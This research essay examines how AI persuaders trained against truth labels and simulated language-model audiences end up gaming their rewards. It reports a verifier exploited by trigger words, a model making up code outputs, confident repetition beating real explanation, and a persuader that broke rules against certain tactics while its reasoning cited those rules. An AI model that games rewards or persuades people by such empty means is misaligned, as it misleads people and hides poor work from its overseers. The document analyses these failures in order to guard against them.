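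The persuader can't safely judge its own claims either. Some trainers let a model label its own answers by majority vote, so it earns reward for giving its most common answer. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Checking the majority answer with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, made a large difference. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers.

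### Six sources of labels

Labels for computer-checked mathematics and code require the least trust. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a theorem with a checked proof is about as certain as a label can be. But the proof concerns a formal statement, which may not match the sentence the audience reads. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. Code has a similar weakness, because tests check only what their writers thought of. An automated attacker found repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Checking is easy once somebody has written the formal statement or the tests, but people seldom argue about claims like these.

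Question sets with gold answers, the answers marked as correct, cover many more subjects and are mostly free. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions examined had some fault, and in about a third the marked answer was wrong. More recent sets have similar problems. An audit in *Jais 3* (2026) removed 6.0% of the 15,675 questions in an Arabic set, and for about half of those, at least two of the three auditing language models attributed the problem to the gold answer. One wrong gold answer gives a persuader two wrong labels, because the correct option is labeled false and an incorrect one is labeled true.

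With reading-comprehension questions, the persuader reads a story that the audience hasn't seen, so the audience doesn't know the answer but the trainer can easily establish it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did this with human judges, who saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Somebody has to read a long text closely to write each question, and ambiguous wording can still make the label unreliable. A larger limitation is that the audience has no existing opinions about invented characters, so the persuader never practises on somebody who is attached to a false belief.

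Professional fact-checks cover claims that people care about, but their ratings can differ. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared the verdicts of two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, on 749 claims that both had checked. The ratings differed for 30.4% of the claims, and for 25.8% after the researchers merged "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true". When they read the differing pairs by hand, they found only one real contradiction. The other differences came from the rating scales, the timing, the emphasis, or claims that were similar but not identical. A trainer who downloads verdicts in bulk without reading the pairs will get a disagreement rate closer to 25.8%. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*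 rated statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was false.

Agreement is much lower when experts rate material they haven't selected themselves. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an exercise in which three professional fact-checkers rated the same 188 social media posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), fact-checking experts labelled claims from AI answers about the news as true or false. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard, such as whether the evidence supported "most" in a claim about what "most states" think of the UN Security Council.

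Usually only one organisation has checked a given claim, so there is no second verdict to compare. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, collected 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations and found only 2,977 claims that more than one organisation had checked, under 3% of the total. They also had to sort thousands of differently worded verdicts into six categories, and the model they trained to do this was right 85% of the time in testing. A trainer who converts verdicts into labels this way could therefore introduce more errors than the fact-checkers made.

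Automated fact-checking is cheaper. DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The models did poorly from memory, and web search helped only moderately. Giving them PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their average score, but the label still comes from PolitiFact in that case. The automated checker in NewsBench, built on the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.69 out of 1 against the experts' final verdicts on a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight. It tended to reject claims that the experts accepted, but when a senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 of these rejections, 60% turned out to be correct or at least arguable, so some of the measured error was the experts' own.

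Resolved forecasts are claims about the future that are labeled once the outcome is known. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and look up the outcomes in January 2026. An expert checked 100 answers, which took 13 minutes each on average, and found four errors. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Some types of questions are much harder to resolve than others. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o got 99.7% of sports outcomes right, but warns that models struggle with the order of events and with evidence that takes work to extract, such as how often a politician said a phrase.

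Forecasts suit the scoring-rule reward particularly well, because it favours leaving the audience 70% confident when the evidence supports 70%, even though the label will be 0 or 1. Trainers also need to check the balance of outcomes. 70.6% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved to "no", so a persuader could do well under the signed reward by arguing for "no" every time.

The last source is scientific consensus, as stated in expert assessments or by fact-checkers who specialise in science. For example, FACTors includes a verdict by the fact-checker Science Feedback that HAARP, an American research facility often featured in conspiracy theories, did not cause recent floods in Spain and New Mexico. These labels cover some questions of great public importance, but there are few of them, and some become outdated when new evidence arrives. Experts also often express their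 conclusions as degrees of confidence, which a trainer would have to keep as probabilities or round to true or false.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the claim. If a conversation's correct signed reward is R, the persuader receives R with probability 1 − e and −R with probability e. Its average reward is

(1 − e)R − eR = (1 − 2e)R

With a label error rate of e = 0.1, a conversation that should receive a reward of 0.40 receives 0.32 on average. The incentive is weaker but still favours true claims as long as e is below one half. The gated reward fails differently because it gives full reward for persuading an audience of a falsehood mislabelled as true. Moving an audience 0.4 toward a false claim should receive no reward, but it receives 0.04 on average, since the gated reward has no penalty to offset these errors.

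Random label errors also change how confident the persuader should leave the audience under the Brier reward. Even when the persuader knows a claim is true, the label will be "true" only with probability 1 − e, so 1 − e replaces p, the persuader's own confidence, in the earlier calculation. The average Brier and logarithmic rewards are then both highest when the audience ends at 1 − e, which is 90% when a tenth of the labels are wrong. These are the average rewards for a true claim when the audience starts at 0.3.

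| Audience ends at | Signed | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.76 |
| 0.9 | +0.48 | +0.36 | +0.79 |
| 0.99 | +0.55 | +0.35 | +0.65 |
| 0.999 | +0.56 | +0.35 | +0.43 |

The Brier reward is almost the same at 90% as at near certainty, while the logarithmic reward falls by almost half. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would again remove the stopping point.

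According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors by a verifier that marks a model's answers right or wrong multiply the speed of learning by 1 − a − b, where a is the rate at which it accepts wrong answers and b is the rate at which it rejects right ones. If both rates are e, this is again 1 − 2e. Experiments partly support the formula. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

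A persuader's attempts at one claim share a label, so a wrong label reverses the rewards for the whole group. This seems to do less harm than errors scattered among individual attempts. In one study of code generation, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by between 3.0 and 4.7 points.

### Errors that follow a pattern

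Random errors average out because the persuader can't tell which labels are wrong. Suppose the persuader knows which of 100 claims are true, but ten are mislabelled. If the errors are scattered, the Brier reward teaches it to leave the audience 90% confident of the truth on every claim. But the errors might all be on physics puzzles like the canoe, because whoever wrote the answers trusted their intuition. The persuader can recognise such puzzles, so it learns to make the audience certain of the intuitive falsehood on those ten claims and of the truth on the other 90.

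| Ten wrong labels in 100 | Average Brier score against the labels | Average Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| All on one kind of claim | 0 | −0.10 |

The audience ends up ten times worse off in the second case, even though the training score is perfect. The persuader has learned to argue well for the labeller's mistakes, and testing it on more claims from the same labeller won't reveal the problem. Mistakes that the labeller shares with the public are also the easiest to argue for. On the canoe question, most of the audience would already agree with a persuader that had been given the wrong label.

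Experiments with mathematics and code show how models learn from such errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a Qwen model on wrong answers it had produced itself. Earlier research had suggested that this did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that research were correct. With those removed, training on wrong answers left the model 8 to 10% less accurate than training on right ones. It earned more reward during training, because the labels matched what it already tended to answer. The same could happen to a persuader if its labels came from a model that tended to make similar mistakes.

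Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They checked 600 database questions from a popular training set and corrected 372. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5 to 12% less accurate. In their mathematics experiments, methods designed to compensate for wrong labels did no better than ordinary training. Most such methods assume that errors are random and occur at a known rate, so they cannot identify a topic on which the labeller is consistently wrong.

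Even scattered errors can become systematic if a model sees the same claims often enough to memorise them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced randomly chosen correct answers with each model's most common wrong one. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. A Llama model deteriorated with 50% replaced, and its training reward rose almost as fast on the wrong answers as on the right ones.

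The worst results come from errors that the model can trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", one model stopped improving at about 64% accuracy, compared with about 86% under a correct verifier. When it was "python", the model began writing code with made-up outputs, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage, because rewarding a rare word makes the model use it more often.

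Fixing the label before the conversation protects against this last failure, because nothing the persuader writes can change the label. The protection is weaker if the persuader chooses its own claims, because it can then drift toward subjects where the labels are wrong and the audience is easy to persuade. If the questions are fixed and the persuader chooses only which side to argue, the damage is limited to questions that are already mislabeled.

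### Rewards that help without being right

Sometimes a model improves even when its rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports one explanation, which is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses another explanation, which is that limits on the size of each update make random rewards change how varied a model's outputs are.

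A model's earlier training affects what it learns from rewards, even random ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints from different stages of one OLMo model's training and trained both on the same outputs with the same random rewards, and they learned different things. Anyone who trains a persuader on truth labels should therefore train a second one with the labels shuffled. If the second model's truth advantage grows as much as the first's, the labels didn't cause the improvement.

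### Half-truths and facts that change

Some claims don't fit a binary label, however careful the labeller is. PolitiFact rated "Members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise" mostly false, while Snopes rated nearly the same claim false. Salaries had not changed since 2009, but a spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. If the claim is labelled false, the persuader gets a reward for lowering the audience's belief in it, and the reward is the same if the audience also stops believing that the budgets rose.

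Using 0.25 as the label for "mostly false" would not solve this. The Brier reward would then teach the persuader to leave the audience 25% confident, even though the facts in this case are well known. Splitting the claim works better, with one label for salaries and another for office budgets. Where a claim can't be split, a trainer can leave it out. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) did this with ambiguous examples in fact-verification benchmarks, moving them into a separate set, and it also corrected the mislabelled examples.

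The default verdict for ambiguous claims also matters. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim and "true" otherwise, including in cases of legitimate disagreement. This is a reasonable way to avoid accusing a news source of error, but using the resulting verdicts as training labels would reward a persuader for making people certain of claims that experts dispute.

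True but misleading statements are harder, because a reader can draw a false conclusion from a correctly labelled statement. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions that they could answer correctly without help, along with a true statement that did not apply to the case. The models switched to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% when the statement was false but seemed to apply. A persuader that convinced its audience of the true statement would receive full reward, since nobody checked what the audience had concluded from it. Such statements are also hard to label as misleading. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often tell how readers were likely to interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when that depended on an omission.

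Labels that go out of date as facts change are a simpler problem to fix. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that a claim about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week. Wilde and colleagues gave their experts the date of each answer for this reason. Whoever trains a persuader can put the date in the claim, so that the label and the probability the audience assigns to it refer to the same moment.

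### Which claims get labels

Fact-checkers mostly choose to check claims that look false. "True" and "mostly true" make up only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes'. To study what people doubt, Wack and Warren collected posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify. Of the posts Grok labeled true or false, it labeled 51.4% true. These labels are Grok's own, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of those it could check.

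Suppose a trainer used PolitiFact's verdicts, labelling 11% of claims true and the remaining 89% false. Under the signed reward, a persuader that argued against every claim would receive an average reward of 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78 for each point it moved the audience, without learning to tell true claims from false ones. If it also argued against every post that people ask Grok about, it would talk them out of something true about half the time. Adding the opposite of every claim to the training set would balance the labels, but the persuader might then learn to recognize which version a fact-checker had originally found suspicious.

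Balancing doesn't help with claims that nobody has checked. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) gives a 2021 figure of about 110,000 fact-checks a year worldwide. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and another AI system, Perplexity, in eight months of 2025. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) reports that the number of fact-checking projects fell from 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026. Community Notes, in which X's users write corrections to posts, doesn't make up the shortfall. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of the doubted posts had no note, and the platform's rules prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post is true.

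More checking would not settle every claim. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory for *LLMPEDIA* and compared a random sample of the claims with Wikipedia and selected websites. They could neither confirm nor refute 30.5% of the sampled claims from these sources. Dropping claims that have no clear verdict, or on which fact-checkers disagree, makes the remaining labels more reliable but moves the training set further from what people argue about. The persuader is then likely to encounter its hardest cases, claims with no label, only after training.

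Resolved forecasts partly avoid this problem, because people can disagree about a question for months before the outcome settles it. A trainer could save the arguments and evidence from that period, hold the conversations using only those, and score them against the outcome. This works for elections, court rulings and inflation figures, but not for disputes about what caused a past event or other questions where no decisive evidence is expected.

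## The simulated audience and how a persuader learns to exploit it

A correct label determines which way the audience should move, but training also requires a measure of how far it moved. That measure nearly always comes from a language model playing the listener, partly because training takes so many conversations. Liu and colleagues ran 64 conversations for each update of their persuader's weights and scheduled 182 updates, or about 11,600 conversations of up to six turns each for one run of a small model. A large run could need millions of exchanges. Another reason is that GRPO compares several attempts at persuading the same listener from the same starting point. A trainer can return a model to that point exactly, but a person would remember the previous attempt.

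The simulated audience is usually a model whose weights stay fixed during training, so it doesn't learn from experience. A person who had heard the same empty phrase a thousand times would stop being persuaded by it, but a fixed model responds to it the same way throughout training. If the phrase does persuade the model, the persuader has thousands of attempts in which to find it by chance.

### Three ways of reading a belief

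The simplest way to measure persuasion is to have the simulated audience rate its support for a claim. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses a scale from 1 to 7 and rewards the persuader according to how far the rating rises. The scale doesn't register small changes. Training raised the average shift in three-round conversations from 0.21 to 0.38 points, equivalent to one extra point in about every six conversations. The rating also depends on what the trainer tells the audience. The paper's prompt describes the audience as rational and hard to manipulate, but adds that the sender "still uses the information objectively". An audience given that instruction has little reason to question a made-up statistic.

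Another approach is to ask the simulated listener for a decision. The listeners that Liu and colleagues built can accept a request, accept it on one condition, reject it or leave the matter open. The persuader can't forge this decision, because the software deletes any decision the persuader writes. But a decision doesn't show partial progress. When the researchers rewarded only results at the end of the conversation, all four attempts earned the same reward in 21% of groups, so the persuader learned nothing from those groups. Late in training, the share reached about 35%.

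PROBE-RPO, the training method Liu and colleagues propose, instead uses the audience model's internal probabilities. After each reply, the software copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question and records the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The reading is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it runs from −1 to +1. The software then discards the copy, so the question doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. There are three questions: whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The reward for a turn is half the change in the average reading. This requires no extra model and takes about 14% as long as writing the audience's reply.

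These questions measure a listener's attitude to a request. To train a persuader toward facts, the trainer would ask about the claim itself, such as whether the water level falls. The readings might then be too extreme to be useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 83.3% of readings were beyond 0.95 in either direction, meaning a probability above about 97% or below about 3%. If readings about facts are similarly extreme, the audience would rarely register 70% confidence, even when a scoring-rule reward favours that level.

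A listener can also appear convinced without making the decision the persuader wants. In one test scenario, a lab manager has to persuade a professor to replicate a result before publishing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing the manager, raised the belief reading to +1.0 by the sixth turn, a complete success by that measure. But the professor kept promising to review the plan, and the verdict was no decision.

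None of these readings works well when the audience already knows the answer. A capable model would probably say immediately that the water in the canoe puzzle falls, so the persuader would have nothing to teach it. The trainer can tell the model to play someone who thinks the water rises, but a large belief shift may then mean only that it has stopped playing the role. Any message that names the right answer could have this effect, even if it explains the answer poorly. Arguments for the wrong answer would not benefit in this way, so the simulation could show a larger truth advantage than a test with people would. Reading-comprehension questions avoid the problem, but only for claims about the hidden story.

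### How overoptimisation happens

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the measured reward is still rising but the quality it is meant to measure has started to fall. Suppose four attempts argue, correctly, that moving the rock into the pool lowers the water level. The table gives invented figures for how much each attempt persuades the simulated audience and how much it would persuade an average person. The trainer can't see the second figure.

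| Attempt | Simulated audience | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled explanation | +10 | +10 |
| Clear explanation | +40 | +40 |
| Shorter explanation plus an appeal to what physicists agree on | +50 | +30 |
| Confident repetition of the answer | +60 | +5 |

The simulated audience moves 40 points on average, and GRPO reinforces only the arguments that move it more than that. It therefore reinforces the repetition most and the appeal to physicists second, and it does not reinforce the clear explanation.

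This does little harm early in training, when the persuader rarely repeats itself or appeals to physicists. Attempts in most groups differ only in how clearly they explain, and clearer explanations move both the model and people more, so the persuader improves at moving both. Once nearly every attempt explains displacement well, the remaining differences in score come mostly from whatever this particular model overreacts to. An attempt with some repetition scores slightly higher, so repetition becomes more common, and later groups contain stronger versions of it. Because messages have a length limit, the repetition eventually crowds out the explanation, and from then on the persuader gets worse at moving people while it gets better at moving the model.

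Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured this effect for reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human raters. One "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters, and its ratings supplied the training data for a second, imperfect one. The researchers then trained language models to score well with the imperfect model and tracked their scores with the gold one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

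R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the one it started from. The divergence measures how much more probable the trained model's outputs have become. A divergence of 7.4, for example, means that they are typically about 1,600 times as probable as they were at the start (e to the power of 7.4). The constant α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how fast exploitation catches up. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this.

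| d | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). Whatever the constants, the whole gain is gone once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. The imperfect score continues to rise, so the loss can't be detected from it. A common precaution is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, the penalty raised the imperfect score but did not measurably improve the true one.

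*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for one known exploit, excessive length, did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the results depend on the amount of preference data as well as on the divergence, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. No published experiment appears to have fitted the curve to a persuader, so nobody can predict where the peak lies for a given simulated audience.

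Liu and colleagues saw training and test results diverge. They trained three persuaders that differed only in how much the turn-by-turn belief readings counted relative to the final outcome, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. With a weight of 1, acceptance in training rose between steps 60 and 80, while acceptance on unseen scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. Anyone choosing a run by its training results would have picked this one, because it finished at 56.7% acceptance, while the run with a weight of 0.5 peaked at 52.1%. But the run with a weight of 0.5 did far better on the unseen scenarios.

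To find out why, the researchers sorted 5,108 of the persuaders' messages by type. Asking about the listener's concerns raised the belief readings most but had no significant effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, increased acceptance most but did the least for the belief readings. The persuader did poorly because the belief readings were a poor guide to the listener's decision, even within a single simulated listener. Training and testing used the same audience model, so the poor results did not come from learning one model's quirks and then being tested on another.

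### What a truth label can't block

A truth label doesn't prevent overoptimisation when the conclusion is true. All four attempts in the canoe example argue for the right answer, so confident repetition scores highest under the gated, signed and scoring-rule rewards.

A label can even make exploitation harder to notice. Suppose a certain phrase adds 30 points to the audience's belief in any claim, true or false, but has no effect on people. Under the signed reward, using it earns 30 points on a true claim and loses 30 on a false one. A persuader that can tell true claims from false ones will learn to use the phrase only for the true ones. Tests with the same audience would then show a large truth advantage and almost no persuasion toward falsehoods, although the phrase contains no evidence.

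Telling the persuader not to use such tricks may not be enough. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that persuaders trained only on outcomes learned effective but illegitimate shortcuts. When the researchers told the model which tactics to avoid, its written reasoning referred to the rules, but its messages still broke them.

### How simulated belief change differs from the human kind

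The amount of damage depends on how closely the audience model's reactions to arguments match people's. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply the poster had marked and one the poster had not. Each model played the poster and judged every reply separately. The models disagreed with the real posters 41% to 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better on factual claims than on questions of values or policy.

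Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human record, because a poster may have skipped a good reply or never read it. But noise can't explain why replies with more words that were absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals.

A simulated audience can match people's views on average and still be a poor guide for training. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models simulated each participant from their starting view, demographics and personality. For five of the six, the average final view did not differ significantly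 from the participants' average. But with all six models, simulated participants changed their views more often than real ones did and by smaller amounts, and none of the models predicted which comments people would find convincing.

That last failure matters most for GRPO, which relies on the audience to rank the attempts. The participants disagreed a good deal among themselves about the comments, which may partly explain the failure, but the models' rankings were more uniform. Training against such a model would therefore steadily push a persuader toward messages that people don't consistently prefer.

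People's beliefs also changed unevenly during conversations. In an experiment from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, people reported their belief after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose responses the researchers sorted into groups, 44 barely moved and 40 moved an average of 44 points toward GPT-5's side. Those 40 moved early and then drifted partway back.

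The same researchers tested a deliberately bad persuader on simulated audiences. Every turn, it simply stated that the claim was true, or false if it was arguing against the claim. This should not persuade anyone, although they did not test it on people. Compared with five leading models, the bad persuader ranked second when the audience was an ordinary language model with a prompt, and first when the prompt also listed related beliefs and the connections between them. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the audience by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. A persuader in training would probably discover quickly that repetition works.

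### Testing on other audiences

One safeguard is to test the persuader on audience models that were not used in its training, since they may not share the training audience's quirks. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* did this with two models. The table shows the average shift on the seven-point scale in three-round conversations, before and after training with GRPO.

| Audience | Before training | After training |
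|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the training audience) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The gain was small with Qwen, and the choice of audience mattered much more than the training. The untrained persuader moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained one moved Llama, so a shift on this scale means little unless the researchers say which model was the audience.

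PROBE-RPO passed a similar test. The persuader trained against Qwen3-14B won full acceptance in 52% of 60 scenarios with that model, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better with each audience than the three untrained persuaders. However, all three audiences followed the same written rules about when to accept, reject or end a conversation. The persuader may have learned to satisfy those rules, which would help it with any model that follows them but not with people, because people don't follow those rules.

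Held-out models are also less independent of one another than they look. Chen and colleagues found that the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A persuader that succeeds with five new models has probably not overfitted to the first one, but it may still be exploiting something all language models share.

Training on several audiences from the start addresses the problem earlier, but the result depends on how the trainer combines their reactions. Suppose an empty phrase moves three audiences by 60, 5 and 5 points, and a good explanation moves each of them by 20. If the persuader is rewarded for the average shift, the phrase scores higher, 23 to 20. If it is rewarded for the smallest of the three shifts, the explanation scores higher, 20 to 5. Rewarding the smallest shift would make quirks of single models nearly useless to the persuader,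 but it wouldn't help with weaknesses common to all three. No published experiment appears to have tested this method on a persuader.

### Building a better audience

A more ambitious approach is to give the audience an explicit rule for changing its mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took such rules from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, adjusts the standard Bayesian calculation with two exponents:

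odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the audience gives the canoe claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence with a strength of 4. When α and β are both 1, the audience follows ordinary Bayesian updating and ends at 50%. An audience that overreacts to evidence, with β = 2, ends at 80%, and one that underreacts, with β = 0.5, ends at 33%. Values of α below 1 represent people who neglect their prior beliefs.

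The researchers tested these rules on trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, with a model playing the court. Large models could roughly follow the rules when a prompt described them. Small models could not, so the researchers trained them by rewarding them for matching the belief calculated by the formula. On settings outside the training range, the average error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 24 to 18 percentage points.

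Cheng and colleagues then trained persuaders to act as the prosecution. Those trained against courts that followed a mixture of rules moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than those trained against only Bayesian courts, and the advantage held when GPT-5-mini was the audience. Samples of their arguments suggest that they learned to stress causal links and anticipate objections. This is encouraging evidence that persuaders learn skills from varied audiences that carry over to others, but it doesn't show that they exploit their audience less. The study measured only how far beliefs moved, and it rewarded the prosecution for a conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty.

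Some evidence also suggests that the rules describe real people. The researchers estimated the parameters of Grether's model from the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions. For the stronger language models, prompts based on these parameters improved the match with real verdicts by roughly 4.7% to 9.1% compared with prompts that described a judge's persona. The gain is modest, and the people who reached these verdicts between 1674 and 1913 were somewhat different from those a persuader would talk to today.

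*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* keeps the audience's beliefs outside the language model. For the claim that social media make people stupid, the audience might have linked beliefs about attention spans and short videos, each with its own probability. A language model breaks the persuader's message into points and estimates which beliefs each point affects. A fixed calculation updates the probabilities, and the language model then writes a reply that matches them. Bare repetition had done so well against ordinary audiences, but it ranked last of six persuaders against this one.

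The best evidence for the new simulated audience is its resistance to repetition. Another language model, acting as judge, scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated audience, but a model's scores are weak evidence about humans. When the researchers compared the simulations with people who had started from the same beliefs, the average errors were 0.143 for the new audience and 0.145 for the ordinary one, too close to show which is more accurate. The method also needs a new map of related beliefs for every claim, which would be laborious for a training set of thousands.

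### Teaching the audience when to give in

Ordinary models often abandon correct answers under pressure. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) subjected nine of them to three rounds of misleading persuasion about difficult exam questions. The best, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases. A persuader trained with such a model as its audience can earn a good reward for almost any argument, so it has little incentive to find better ones. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) explores one possible defence, fine-tuning models on examples of persuasion that had fooled them.

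Training the audience only to resist creates the opposite problem. The audience can learn to reject correct arguments too, and then the persuader gets no reward for a good explanation. Persuasion-balanced training therefore has the model practise both keeping a right answer under pressure and giving up a wrong one when corrected. The method is meant to make models better discussion partners, and it is an open question whether a persuader trained against such a model would explain things better to people.

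Truth labels make this kind of training easy to set up, because they show which changes of mind were improvements. But it makes the audience less realistic. An audience that has learned to recognise good arguments will respond to truth more reliably than people do, especially people who are unsure of the answer, as many of Jones and colleagues' participants were. A persuader could learn useful habits from a more discerning audience, but its truth advantage with that audience would be little evidence of its truth advantage with the public. If the trainer keeps retraining the audience against the persuader's new tricks, the audience gradually becomes a checker, which is meant to judge arguments correctly instead of imitating a human listener.

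### Checking against people

Only a test on people can show whether a persuader changes people's minds. In the human study in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, forty-five participants read conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade the Llama audience, and judged whether the audience had changed its rating reasonably. They approved of the direction of the change 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third, and they scored its size at about 5 out of 7. The simulated changes therefore looked plausible to readers, but the participants did not report their own beliefs, and none of them saw the trained persuader. Liu and colleagues have not tested their persuader on people either.

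A better check would pause training at intervals and have people talk either to the current persuader or to an earlier version of it. If the current version shifted the simulated audience's beliefs more than the earlier one did, but not people's beliefs, the trainer would know to stop or change the audience. This check needs many people. Suppose individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 people talking to each version, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 7 points, which could easily hide the effect of a few hundred updates. With 1,000 people per version, the margin is about 2 points. A trainer could afford to run such checks a few times during training, but not after every update.

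Using people as the audience throughout would not solve the problem, even if it were affordable. What someone reports believing is an imperfect measure of what they have understood, and a persuader can learn to exploit that gap as well. Jones and colleagues' participants often gave up correct answers even to an adviser that had always been wrong. An adviser that can do this without any training in persuasion could presumably get people to agree with true claims by equally poor means. A human check should therefore also ask participants to use what they have learned. Somebody who has understood the canoe puzzle should be able to say what happens if the rock is replaced by a block of wood that floats. (The water level stays the same.)

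Measuring belief again after a delay would catch some shallow persuasion, because agreement that comes from social pressure may fade once the conversation is over. But a delay works differently with a simulated audience. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers asked models for their position again after eight unrelated interactions. For a GPT model and a Mistral model, persuasive tactics increased the share of changes that lasted, and changes produced by appeals to authority and to evidence lasted best. For a Llama model, almost no changes faded, and lasting changes were most common when the researchers used no persuasive tactic. Researchers can infer very little about an argument from a lasting change in such a model.

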